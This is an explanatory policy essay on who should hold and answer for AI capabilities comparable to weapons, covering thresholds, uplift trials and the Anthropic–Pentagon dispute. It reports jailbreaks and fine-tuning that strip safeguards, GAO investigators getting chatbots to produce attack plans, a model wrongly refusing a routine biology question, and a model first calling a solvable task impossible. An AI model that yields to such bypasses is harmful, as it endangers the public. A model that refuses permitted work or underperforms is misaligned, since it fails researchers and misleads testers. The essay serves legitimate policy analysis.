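# Putting AI capabilities comparable to weapons under accountable public control

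## What is to be controlled, and what accountable control means

A weapon-equivalent capability is an ability of an AI system that, if misused, could cause harm on the scale of weapons that states already restrict. Breaking into the software that runs a power grid would qualify, and so might guiding an untrained person through making a pathogen. Private companies build the systems that come closest to having such capabilities. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about whether these capabilities should be held by public authorities, companies under public rules, public institutions that use them in their ordinary work, or nobody. They also disagree about how to make the holder answerable, and they often misunderstand each other because "control" and "accountability" each have several meanings.

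### Models, weights and safeguards

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, where "general-purpose" means that one model can do many kinds of work, such as drafting a contract, writing a program or explaining a chemistry paper. Developers train a model by running enormous amounts of data through a network of simple processing units, while an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between the units whenever the output is wrong. The numbers that record those strengths are the model weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, whereas copying the finished weights costs almost nothing.

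Developers train the model to refuse harmful requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and check who holds an account. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past these safeguards. Bengio and colleagues found that jailbreaks had become harder to devise, though users could still sometimes get harmful answers by rewording a request or splitting it into smaller steps. A British government notice of December 2025, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, reported that the government's testers had found some way around the safeguards of every system they tried.

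Most safeguards also depend on the developer running the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot then recall those copies or see what people do with them. Users can remove the model's trained refusals by fine-tuning it, which means giving it a short round of further training. A writer in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) described this as easy and inexpensive.

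### Why a model is not a bomb

Nuclear weapons are the usual comparison. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The usual justifications in these works are the scale of possible harm and the fact that both technologies have peaceful and military uses. The works also acknowledge large differences, some of which directly affect what a government could hope to control.

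AI models are harder to control than nuclear weapons partly because they can be copied. Nobody can count the copies of a file, whereas a state can count its warheads, and export rules restrict the missiles and aircraft needed to deliver them. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which compares AI with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, adds that developers can conceal training runs and that testing for a dangerous capability requires building the system that has it. Concealment is surely harder for the largest models, which need huge numbers of specialised chips, and Hatz describes research on governing those chips roughly as states govern fissile material. But the researchers who developed that idea admit that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undo controls on hardware.

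Civilian and military uses are also harder to separate for AI than for nuclear technology. Nuclear weapons have mainly military value, and inspectors can partly observe the enrichment of uranium. The same AI capability can help a bank find and repair a flaw in its software or help a thief exploit it. A government that blocks access to this capability therefore also blocks access to a commercial product and a means of defence.

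Control also depends on who builds the technology. For much of the twentieth century, governments paid for the most consequential technologies and so set the terms of their use (FitzGerald and Parziale, *As technology goes democratic, nations lose military control*, 2017). *The AI Balance of Power* (Segal, 2026) reports that the US government put about $3.3 billion into nondefence AI research in fiscal year 2025, while US private investment in AI had exceeded $109 billion in 2024. The two figures cover different periods and leave out defence spending, but no plausible correction would close the gap. Company heads consequently make decisions that have no close military precedent. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) points out that a launch order kills directly, whereas the release of a model does its harm later, through the people who use it.

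### The capabilities most often compared with weapons

Offensive cyber operations, which involve finding and exploiting flaws in other people's systems, are the best documented of these capabilities. On 1 December 2026 the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, reported that two OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off had broken into its hardest test network without human help (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). Britain's cyber defence agency, the NCSC, responded with a public warning (*A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, 2026).

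Help with biological weapons means giving people the knowledge they lack to obtain, grow or alter a dangerous pathogen. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would give novices this help. Bengio and colleagues say it is hard to tell how much the need for materials still holds novices back.

Autonomous military use covers weapons that choose and attack targets without a person approving each strike. Mass surveillance covers reading and cross-matching a whole population's messages, movements and records, which once required more analysts than any state could employ. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, fell out with the US military over these two uses in early 2026. The most likely abuser in both cases is a government, so keeping models away from criminals by handing them to the state may make this danger worse.

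Automated AI research means AI systems designing and training better AI systems. It harms nobody by itself, but people list it with the other dangerous capabilities because it could bring all of them sooner, and faster than anyone can test for them.

### Four powers inside the word "control"

In the debate over whether governments will take over AI companies, "nationalization" tends to stand for every kind of state control. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) objects that the word hides more precise questions about custody, release and decision rights. It helps to separate four powers:

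- Ownership is legal title to the company or the model, with the right to its profits and to appoint its managers.
- Custody is physical and legal possession of the weights and of the machines that run them.
- Release authority is the power to decide whether, when and to whom a model is made available.
- Use authority is the power to decide what a model may be used for, above all by the state itself.

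Different bodies can hold different kinds of control over the same model, as an invented case shows. A firm called Tern, owned by pension funds, trains a model that is very good at breaking into industrial software. The weights are stored in a data centre belonging to a cloud company, whose staff control access to them. A statute forbids Tern to offer the model to anyone until a safety regulator approves. A committee of ministers decides which police, intelligence and military operations may use it.

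Suppose the state now buys out the pension funds. Ownership changes, but the same cloud staff hold the keys, the regulator still decides who gets access, and the ministers still choose the operations. If a spy copies the weights, custody has failed, and neither the owner nor the regulator could have prevented it by using their own powers well. If the ministers let the police run the model over every citizen's phone records, the abuse is only in use authority, and the weights may still be secure and the release lawful.

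The powers depend on one another. Anyone with custody can in practice defy those who hold the other powers, which is why a stolen copy is so serious. Publishing the weights cannot be undone, because everyone who downloads them gains custody and no release decision remains to be made. In most cases today, a company holds several of the powers. Anthropic was exercising release authority over its own property when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, from the public and made it available to selected organisations.

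### What accountability requires

People use the term "accountability" even more loosely. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), complained that the concept had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed defining it narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, court, auditor or professional body. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

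This definition excludes much that is called accountability. A company that publishes a long safety report is transparent, but it has not been held to account if no particular body has to examine the report and the company can face no consequences. Consulting the public before a decision allows participation but does not by itself hold anyone to account. An official who can order a company to withdraw a model has control over the company, but that power does not determine whom the official answers to. The distinction between control and accountability matters most for proposals to move AI into public hands, because they usually give the state more control over companies but may not give anyone more control over the state.

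Scholars have disagreed about whether the definition of accountability should include the threat of consequences; some hold that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens argues that it should, because the possibility of a sanction separates being held to account from merely offering information. The consequences can be a forced resignation, a ruined reputation or a veto, as well as fines or prosecutions.

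The definition is difficult to apply to AI for two reasons. First, Bovens had public bodies in mind, chiefly those of the European Union, and a private developer may have no duty to explain itself to anyone but its shareholders until a law creates one. Second, accountability in this sense comes after the conduct, and a hearing cannot retrieve weights that someone has already copied. Bovens would reply that officials who expect to face questions adjust their conduct in advance, and that a forum with a veto can stop a decision before it takes effect. The veto matters more than this anticipation when the potential harm is on the scale of a weapon's.

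Put to a real arrangement, the definition yields five questions.

1. Who decides? The forum has to know whom to summon. Bovens calls the usual failure "the problem of many hands": a decision crosses so many desks that outsiders cannot tell whose it was.
2. Under what law? A forum needs a standard to judge by. Courts give the least ambiguous form of accountability because they apply detailed written rules.
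3. Who is told? Nobody can question a decision they have not heard of. Where the capability is secret, the forum may have to be a few legislators, judges or auditors with security clearance.
4. Who can reverse the decision? This asks for a body other than the decider, with the power to act in time.
5. What follows abuse? The answer should name a penalty, and someone able and willing to impose it.

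Tern's regulator might do well on all five questions if it operates under a statute, must publish its reasons, is subject to appeal in court, and has a head whom a minister can dismiss. The committee of ministers might do badly if it meets in secret, under no specific law, and reports only to the prime minister who appointed it. The first question would then have an answer, but the other four would have weak answers or none.

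### What "democratic" adds

Accountability is democratic only when the authority can be traced to an elected body and voters or their representatives can take it away. A company's board can be accountable to shareholders, or a general to a monarch, without meeting this standard. Bovens describes a chain in which voters delegate power to representatives, representatives to ministers, and ministers to officials, and each answers to whoever delegated power to them. An arrangement is democratically accountable to the extent that elected bodies can find out what the executive is doing and make it change course.

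Passing that test does not guarantee good answers to the five questions. The US president is elected and can be removed, yet has sole authority to order a nuclear launch. Gibbons notes that members of Congress have proposed limits on this power, that most Americans polled are uncomfortable with it, and that some other nuclear states require more than one person to decide. She compares the president's position with that of the heads of AI companies, who also decide alone on matters that could eventually harm millions. Those executives also lack the president's mandate. Conversely, a court that strikes down an abuse may be an excellent check on power despite having only a remote connection to the voters.

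### The range of arrangements

In *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, Johansen and Kruck (2025) sort the many ways states can control what private experts build into four modes, based on how the United States has dealt with developers of autonomous weapons. These modes are the middle rows of the table, between company self-restraint and state ownership. The table leaves out a ban on building the capability, since under a ban there would be no model to hold.

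| Arrangement | Who owns the model | Who decides on release | What the state relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company self-restraint | Company | Company | The company's own published limits |
| Soft regulation | Company | Company, perhaps after voluntary testing | Guidelines without enforcement |
| Hard regulation | Company | Company within binding rules, or a regulator where the law requires a permit | Monitoring and penalties |
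| Shared capacity | Company, state or both | Whoever the agreement names | Pooled staff, money and machines |
| State capacity | State, for the models it builds | State, for those models | Its own experts and laboratories |
| State ownership | State | State, unless it delegates the decision | Title to the company |

These modes overlap in practice, and a government may use several at once. Johansen and Kruck argue that in choosing among them a government trades competence against control, because the firms that know most are the hardest to direct, and if the state directs them tightly it loses some of the expertise it wanted from them. By their account, the United States has moved through all four modes over several decades without settling on one.

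Opinions vary widely on who should control AI. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs must not hold. According to a forecast in The Cairo Review, the United States will leave the companies in private hands but treat them increasingly like defence contractors. The government would first require reporting, then set conditions on who may use a model, and then require secure facilities and priority access for itself. It would seriously consider outright ownership only if those steps disappointed it or a crisis intervened.

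## Deciding which capabilities count as weapons

An authority that wants to control weapon-equivalent capabilities first has to identify them. It names a harm, such as the release of an engineered virus. Testers then measure what researchers call "uplift", which is how much a model adds to what people could already do with a search engine, a library and their own training. Finally, the authority sets a threshold, and special rules apply to capabilities above it.

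Most of the disagreement is about uplift, which is how much a model adds to what someone could already do. A model that repeats a textbook's chapter on anthrax adds nothing for someone who owns the textbook, but one that does an expert's work in an afternoon may add a great deal, even if every fact it uses is public, because few people have access to an expert. Measured uplift therefore depends on who is using the model and on whether the tester counts saved time and labour as well as new knowledge.

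### Measuring what a model adds

When the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US Congress's auditor, tested four public chatbots in spring 2026, its main finding was that they saved time. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released that November, describes how investigators asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for help with attacks. Two produced instructions for a vehicle bomb meant to kill many people. The other two produced plans for attacking the electricity grid, one with a drone and one with firearms. Each plan took less than 12 hours. The safeguards reacted every time, for example by refusing or by suspending the account, but the investigators got past them with common techniques. Although none of the information was new, GAO judged that the chatbots had done in hours what would otherwise take weeks or months.

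*AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (ABC News, 2026) reported that the investigators ran each platform once, on a randomly assigned scenario, and checked the bomb instructions with a bomb-squad commander. One run can show that safeguards can fail, but not how often. The test covered only the chatbots, so the "weeks or months" an unaided plotter would need is an estimate. The companies told GAO that they had since improved their safeguards. A car bomb is hard to classify. States restrict explosives, and a large bomb can kill dozens of people, but terrorists built such bombs long before chatbots existed. A definition of weapons that included everything that speeds up a plot would also include online maps.

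The evidence is better in biology, where researchers have run controlled trials. The research group Active Site ran the largest public trial in a working laboratory between June and August 2025 and reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. According to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the team recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to carry out the core tasks needed to make a virus from scratch. Half could use only the internet, and the other half also had the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

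The models made no clear difference. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that 5.2% of the group with AI (about four people) finished the whole workflow, against 6.6% of the group without it (about five). The P value was 0.759, meaning that if AI had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about three times in four. With so few finishers, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, and Active Site did see a positive trend, with the AI group having more success on 16 of 17 points of comparison.

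The result surprised people because the models had done so well on tests. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, notes that OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. One explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, the feel for laboratory work that people acquire only by doing it. If that were the only cause, better models would change little. But in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' chat transcripts and found that the models' frequent wrong advice was a second cause. In one example, a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong way of joining them, while a 2026 model got both right.

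This matters for where to draw a line, because bad advice becomes less of a barrier with each new model. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, add that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard. Someone with correct advice still has to produce a living culture, and only a new trial with 2026 models could show how often people succeed. The question is closer to settled for work done entirely at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks. The novices with AI did better than the other group and even outperformed experts, despite the models' safeguards.

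All these people were novices. A trained virologist needs less help and could do more damage with it, and developers have begun to test models for skills that would be useful to such experts. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes three of these tests from November 2026. One tests whether the model can predict the outcomes of unpublished experiments, using 21 results from seven academics. Another tests whether it can invent new methods in computational biology. The third measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow it can run by itself, with harmless organisms in place of dangerous ones.

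### The evidence from code-breaking and hacking

In computer security the model can do the whole job, so testers don't have to estimate what an unskilled user could do with its advice. One example is HAWK, a digital signature scheme in which AI helped find a weakness. Digital signatures prove that a message or program comes from its stated sender, and HAWK was designed to withstand future quantum computers. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) describes it as experimental. HAWK was a candidate in a US government competition for new standards and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

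Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains how Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack on HAWK. The researcher in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and gave the model little more than project-management advice. Several copies of the model read the literature, ran experiments and exchanged messages. One copy dismissed the crucial idea as infeasible before another made it work. Finding the attack took about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 in usage costs. For HAWK's smallest key size, the attack cuts the expected work of recovering the secret key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

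The attack on HAWK is an unusually good measure of uplift because the record shows what human experts had managed in two years and what a non-specialist then achieved with the model. It caused no harm, since nobody had deployed HAWK and its larger keys remain impractical to attack. Reviewers in these competitions have also broken candidates before, including one in an hour on a laptop. So a capability can belong on the list even if its best public demonstration hurt no one.

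*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, examines whether Mythos Preview was exceptional. It splits hacking into two skills, one of which is exploit development, or turning a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into an index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

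The other skill, finding flaws, had no good benchmark because models already scored near the top of the existing ones. Epoch AI instead looked at the number of serious flaws that 21 large organisations reported. These exceeded the 2025 average by 142% in April 2026 and 262% in May, as some of the organisations got access to Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had also provided up to $100 million in usage credits, and a surge in spending on older models might have found many of the same flaws. The maintainers of curl, which is widely used and heavily audited software, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. Their lead developer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. An official who relied on the number of reported flaws would have credited the model with an increase that may be due largely to the spending.

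### Lines based on computing power

Legislators, agencies and companies have tried four ways of turning this kind of evidence into a rule. The rule can depend on the resources behind a model, the scale of the harm, measured capability, or a secret test.

In its *Advanced AI Framework* of June, Anthropic (2026) proposed using developers' resources to decide which of them to regulate. The rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (ten trillion trillion) and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would have to test for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. An agency would review the criteria at least once a year.

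Such a threshold is easy to apply. A developer knows roughly how much computing a training run will take before it starts, an auditor can check the accounts, and universities and small firms avoid the paperwork. The threshold covers the largest general-purpose models, including ones whose dangerous abilities nobody has yet thought to test for. It doesn't cover a specialised model that is small but dangerous, or any developer that is over the computing limit but under both financial limits.

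A computing limit also becomes less effective over time, because developers learn to get the same performance from less computing. Suppose a capability requires 10²⁶ operations today, ten times the limit, and that this requirement falls threefold each year. It would be 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two, and would fall below the limit after about two years and one month. The threefold rate is only an assumption, and the result is sensitive to it. The limit would work for 3.3 years if the requirement fell twofold each year, and for 1.4 years if it fell fivefold.

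Anthropic accepts that the computing needed to reach a given capability may fall, though it gives no rate, and suggests that a capability threshold may eventually make sense. Until then, the yearly review could lower the computing limit. If the computing needed fell threefold each year, the review would have to cut the limit by two thirds every year to keep covering the same capabilities, and each cut would bring in more models that cannot do anything alarming. The financial tests would exempt the smaller firms that make these models, but they would also exempt a small firm whose model matched the previous year's most dangerous one.

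An attack also uses computing after the model has been trained. Mythos Preview used $100,000 worth of running time on HAWK after its training had finished. A limit on training operations would treat the model the same however much its user could spend on running it.

### Lines based on harm

California's SB 53, a state law on frontier AI, defines catastrophic risk as the risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's framework recommends a definition in line with that one but without the figures, referring only to "significant death, injury, or damage". Under the framework, computing and money determine which companies are covered, and harm determines which risks they must manage.

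A harm line is attractive because it is based on what people fear. It does not become outdated as computing gets cheaper, and it covers methods of attack that no one has invented yet. Legislators can also debate whether 50 is the right number without understanding how models work.

A definition based on harm is hard to apply because it requires forecasting harm that hasn't happened yet. Anthropic's version also requires judging whether the model would "materially contribute" to the harm, which is the uplift problem again. Reasonable people could read the trial with 153 novices as showing that the risk was low in 2025, or that it would be high within a year. Harm thresholds also exclude harms that are large only in total, such as a hundred thousand small frauds. Mass surveillance might never cross the threshold, since it can do lasting damage to a country's politics without killing anyone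 or destroying property.

### Lines based on tests, open and secret

Measured capability is the most direct of the four. Testers give the model tasks that resemble the dangerous activity, and the rules apply if it succeeds. The rules therefore cover a small model that performs like a large one, and can exempt a large model that performs poorly. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models this way. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. Epoch AI notes that the model took over one of the institute's practice networks in three of ten attempts, which no other model had done.

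However, tests go out of date quickly. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend. At these rates, if a legislature took two years to agree on a threshold, capabilities would double several times in the meantime.

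Tests can also understate what a model can do. When an Anthropic researcher asked Mythos Preview to improve on known attacks against a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, the model at first responded that the task was impossible. After a few messages telling it to aim higher, it worked for days and found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. A tester who stopped after the first run would have recorded no capability. According to Epoch AI, some early comparisons of Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 went wrong because people had tested an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview than the one Anthropic gave to its partners.

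On 2 June, the US president signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for assessing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and protects government networks, decides which models meet that threshold after consulting other officials. Developers can ask whether a model qualifies and may then give the government early access, but the order does not require them to do either.

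Keeping the test secret prevents developers from training a model to pass or deliberately fail it, and lets testers use flaws and techniques that would be dangerous to publish. But the law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model is covered, and that the public gets no chance to comment on the criteria, as it usually does when US agencies set standards. Foreign developers may also hesitate to hand a model to an American intelligence agency. The order makes clear who decides, but outsiders have no published standard by which to judge the decision. The test also covers only hacking, so a model that could guide a novice through making a biological virus would not become a covered frontier model for that reason.

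The four approaches classify actual cases differently. In the last row of the table, we return to Tern, the imaginary firm whose model breaks into industrial software, and assume that it trained the model with 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

| Case | Computing and company size | Scale of harm | Measured capability | US classified benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview weakens HAWK | Covered if training passed 10²⁵ operations | Not on this evidence, as nobody used HAWK | Covered if the tests include code-breaking | Possibly; the tests are secret |
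| A leading chatbot plans a car bomb | Developer covered, but bombs are not among the four risks | Covered if the model materially helps and the toll could pass 50 | Only if testers look at conventional attacks | No |
| A model corrects a novice's virus protocol | Covered if the model and developer are large enough | Covered if the help is material | Covered | No |
| Tern's small hacking model | No | Covered | Covered | Covered if Tern asks for an assessment |

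No approach in the table does well on every row, which is a reason to combine them. A regulator can use computing power as an easy way to choose which models to test, and then use the test results to decide which rules apply. Small models that someone has reason to suspect need a separate route to testing.

### The nuclear comparison

Officials often compare AI to nuclear weapons, which is also a way of classifying it. Gibbons cites a US congressional commission that in 2024 recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire advanced AI, and an energy secretary who called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". The comparison correctly implies that a government cannot wait for the first disaster to learn whether the danger is real. Gibbons also accepts the analogy as a warning against one-person control.

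Nuclear weapons are a poor guide to where the line should go. They need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are scarce and which inspectors can weigh, so Congress could write much of the Atomic Energy Act around listed materials. Computing power is the nearest substitute in AI, but the amount needed to reach a given capability falls by about two thirds every year, unlike the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb.

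General-purpose models are also harder to classify than warheads. A state can classify a warhead as an object, but it would have to classify particular abilities or uses of a model that millions of people also use to write letters. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre compare AI to electricity and think an attempt to "bottle up" the technology is unlikely to succeed. They write that banning all of it would be like nineteenth-century states declaring "No industrialization."

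A state has to decide whether an open-weight model's capabilities count as weapons before the model is released, because listing it afterward has no effect on the copies already made. Public release has no nuclear counterpart, since a state that reclassifies a reactor design can still restrict access to the reactor.

The critics draw different conclusions from this. Gibbons argues that the nuclear framing is misdirecting policy, and that the real lesson is that the US government needs time and space to deal with the threats from advanced AI. Lamberth and Scharre, who write about military AI, still think states could ban some applications, provided the rules are clear and each state can check that the others comply. But they find that arms control has worked best for weapons of little military value. States gave up most chemical weapons but kept the far more terrible nuclear ones because they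 are so useful. If the most capable models are as valuable as the comparison implies, governments will be reluctant to ban their own use of them.

Nuclear safety may be a better precedent than nuclear weapons. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) describes a plan by Senator Mark Kelly under which US technical, defence, intelligence and health agencies would set AI hazard levels covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with safeguards for each level. The US Department of Energy already grades nuclear hazards, and health officials grade laboratories by the germs they handle. With several levels, misjudging a model would mean somewhat too much or too little protection, whereas a single threshold would put it under full control or none. The agencies would have six months to publish the standards, and they would still need tests good enough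 to assign a model to a level.

### Signs of a badly placed line

States have drawn such lines in the wrong place before. Lamberth and Scharre recall that the pre-1914 ban on poison gas covered only gas released from projectiles, so Germany's first large chlorine attack, at Ypres, was technically allowed because it used canisters. The 1899 ban on expanding bullets was too broad. Police forces now use these bullets widely, partly because they are less likely to pass through one person and hit another. A later ban on blinding lasers avoided both errors by prohibiting weapons designed to blind, regardless of the laser's power. That approach is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, which its developer did not design for any particular use.

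One sign that the rules are too narrow is a dangerous capability in a model they do not cover. Officials can check for this by running the tests for covered models on the best uncovered ones every few months. Other warning signs are training runs that stop just short of the limit and a benchmark on which every new model scores near the maximum. Some evidence suggests that rules covering only the leading companies' hacking models are already too narrow. Epoch AI cites a security start-up, AISLE, which claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets a joint warning from the cyber agencies of the United States and four allies to mean that they no longer believe anyone can keep such capabilities from malicious users. AISLE's claim is weaker,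 since recognising a flaw is much easier than exploiting it, and Epoch AI found the largest jump in exploitation.

When too many capabilities are counted as weapons, people doing ordinary work complain. In a September example from *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a molecular biologist asked several models how a standard laboratory treatment breaks open human cells in patient samples, which makes it easier to read the DNA of whatever is infecting the patient. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Four leading open-weight models answered, and the biologist gave the best two answers 85%, compared with 75% for an older Claude model. One of the 85% answers cost five cents.

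One question and one grader are too little to show which model is best, but they do show that a refused researcher turns next to an open-weight model, whose developer cannot withdraw it or monitor its use. The regulator's next step would be to ask the same models a truly dangerous question under controlled conditions. If they answer that too, the current restrictions are hindering honest users without keeping dangerous answers from everyone else.

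## Deciding who should hold them: the state, companies or no one

Once officials decide that a capability counts as a weapon, they must decide who may have it. Much of the argument about this dates from March 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop two limits on the US military's use of its models and the Defense Department labeled the company a "supply chain risk". The dispute was about who had authority over how the models were used, but commentators soon extended it to who should be allowed to build them. Chronicles' *Trump, Anthropic, and What We Should Fear from AI* complained that almost nobody had explained why private companies should be free to build such systems at all.

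### The state's monopoly on force

The best-known case for the state came from Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery. Gruber (2026) quotes its central passage. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had publicly compared advanced AI to nuclear weapons, and Thompson asked what would follow if the comparison were true:

1. Some capabilities, such as nuclear weapons, are so powerful that they limit what even the United States can do.
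2. Advanced AI is on its way to becoming one of them.
3. A company that builds it and keeps the final say over its use is therefore building a power base that could rival the US military.
4. The US government will not tolerate a rival of that kind.

Thompson concluded that Anthropic could either leave the final say to Congress and the president or expect the government to destroy the company or remove Amodei. Thompson also thought that the models at the time were obviously too weak to rival the military, so the argument is about future models.

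In *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, on his blog Noahpinion, the economics blogger Noah Smith treats the fourth premise as a requirement. He argues that the state needs a monopoly on the use of force, because a state that a private force can defeat can no longer make laws, keep people safe or carry out what voters want. This is why Americans may own guns but not nuclear bombs. Smith then supposes that a company builds a superintelligence, an AI that outperforms people at nearly everything, that obeys its owner. He concludes that the head of that company would rule the world, and that if several companies succeeded, their heads would be warlords.

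Max Weber, the German sociologist, defined the state in 1919 by its successful claim to a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force within a territory. His definition concerns who may authorise force, so it allows for private makers and owners of weapons. American companies build missiles, and private guards carry guns, on terms the state sets. Even if every premise holds, then, the argument from this monopoly supports public authority over military use of AI, and probably a public veto on release, but not state ownership of the company that develops it.

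The third premise is also weaker than the nuclear comparison suggests. A stolen warhead works without its maker, whereas a frontier model runs in large data centres that need electricity, chips and staff, and a government can cut off all three. A company could rival the state by force only if its model achieved something decisive before officials reacted. Companies can also gain power over a government by becoming hard to replace. Programmable Mutter's *Who loses from the Anthropic fight* points out that the Trump administration relied on AI companies for its plans to reshape the public sector, so disciplining them risked damaging those plans.

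Smith's second argument is about customers. It imagines an angry teenager who gets a jailbroken AI agent to design a lethal virus and order a sample from a laboratory. Smith suspects the only reason governments don't yet regulate agents as weapons is that nobody has used one that way. The scenario assumes that the agent gives correct advice and that the laboratory fills the order, and the trials with novices leave it uncertain whether the advice would be correct. But even if Smith is right, giving the Pentagon the final say over military use wouldn't stop the teenager. That would take rules on release, safeguards and laboratories.

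### Whether states will take control and whether they should

Thompson's fourth premise is a prediction that a government will crush a company that defies it. In remarks that TBPN Digest (2026) summarised, Thompson called the argument descriptive, declined to endorse the department's conduct and criticised the administration's approach to digital surveillance. The prediction gives companies a reason to be careful, but it doesn't show that the government would be right to crush them.

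Wiblin (2026), a podcast host who has argued for years for more government oversight of AI, accuses Thompson of sliding from one claim to the other. The accusation is partly fair, since Thompson's essay treats power as settling what Anthropic ought to accept. But the essay also makes a milder recommendation. In a passage that a Hacker News commenter quotes, Thompson calls for new laws and stronger accountable oversight, and warns that letting an unelected executive decide would lead to despotism. Readers disagreed about the essay. Nilay Patel called it "a full-throated case for fascism", while Gruber saw a case against rule by corporations and added that Congress was missing from the whole affair.

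Wiblin also tests the prediction against events. A government that saw frontier AI as a private nuclear weapon would presumably act on the whole industry, try to stop designs leaking to China, propose legislation and keep AI researchers on its side. Instead the department punished one company over contract terms, then accepted the same conditions for ending a contract from OpenAI that it had called intolerable from Anthropic. On that evidence the dispute looks more like a political fight than a state defending its monopoly. The June executive order fits Thompson better, because it covers the whole industry and puts an intelligence agency in charge of the test. But participation is voluntary, so the order falls far short of seizure.

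The argument that the state *should* have the final say needs a further premise. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, supplied one when he said that elected leaders, not company executives, should regulate the military. He argues that even an innocent-looking term, such as a ban on targeting civilians, requires someone to judge who is a civilian and what counts as targeting, and that a supplier that helps make those judgements is making government policy.

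Wiblin accepts that this could justify ending the contract and buying from someone else. It doesn't justify punishing a seller who says no, because the freedom to refuse government work is part of what distinguishes a democracy from a state like North Korea. Wiblin adds that a far-sighted defence secretary might welcome contractual limits as a restraint on a less scrupulous successor. But the successor can renegotiate the contract, so a statute would be a more lasting restraint.

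### Taking the weapon from its owners

In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026), a journalist who covers national security, argues that the owners of AI companies should not be trusted with the technology. Outsiders cannot see into the companies, so they cannot tell whether the people inside are building something that might kill everyone or exaggerating to raise money, and Ackerman thinks either is reason for distrust. The article calls control of the technology a "sovereignty question" that the people must win, and its proposal would pay the owners nothing.

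If the companies are exaggerating, there is no weapon to seize, and the public would acquire overvalued software firms when prosecuting them for fraud would have been enough. If they are telling the truth, seizure moves a weapon of mass destruction from executives to the security agencies. Ackerman does not admire those agencies, and complains in the essay that the AI industry is embedding itself in them. The conclusion therefore depends on a public holder that answers to "the people", which the existing agencies do not do by Ackerman's own account.

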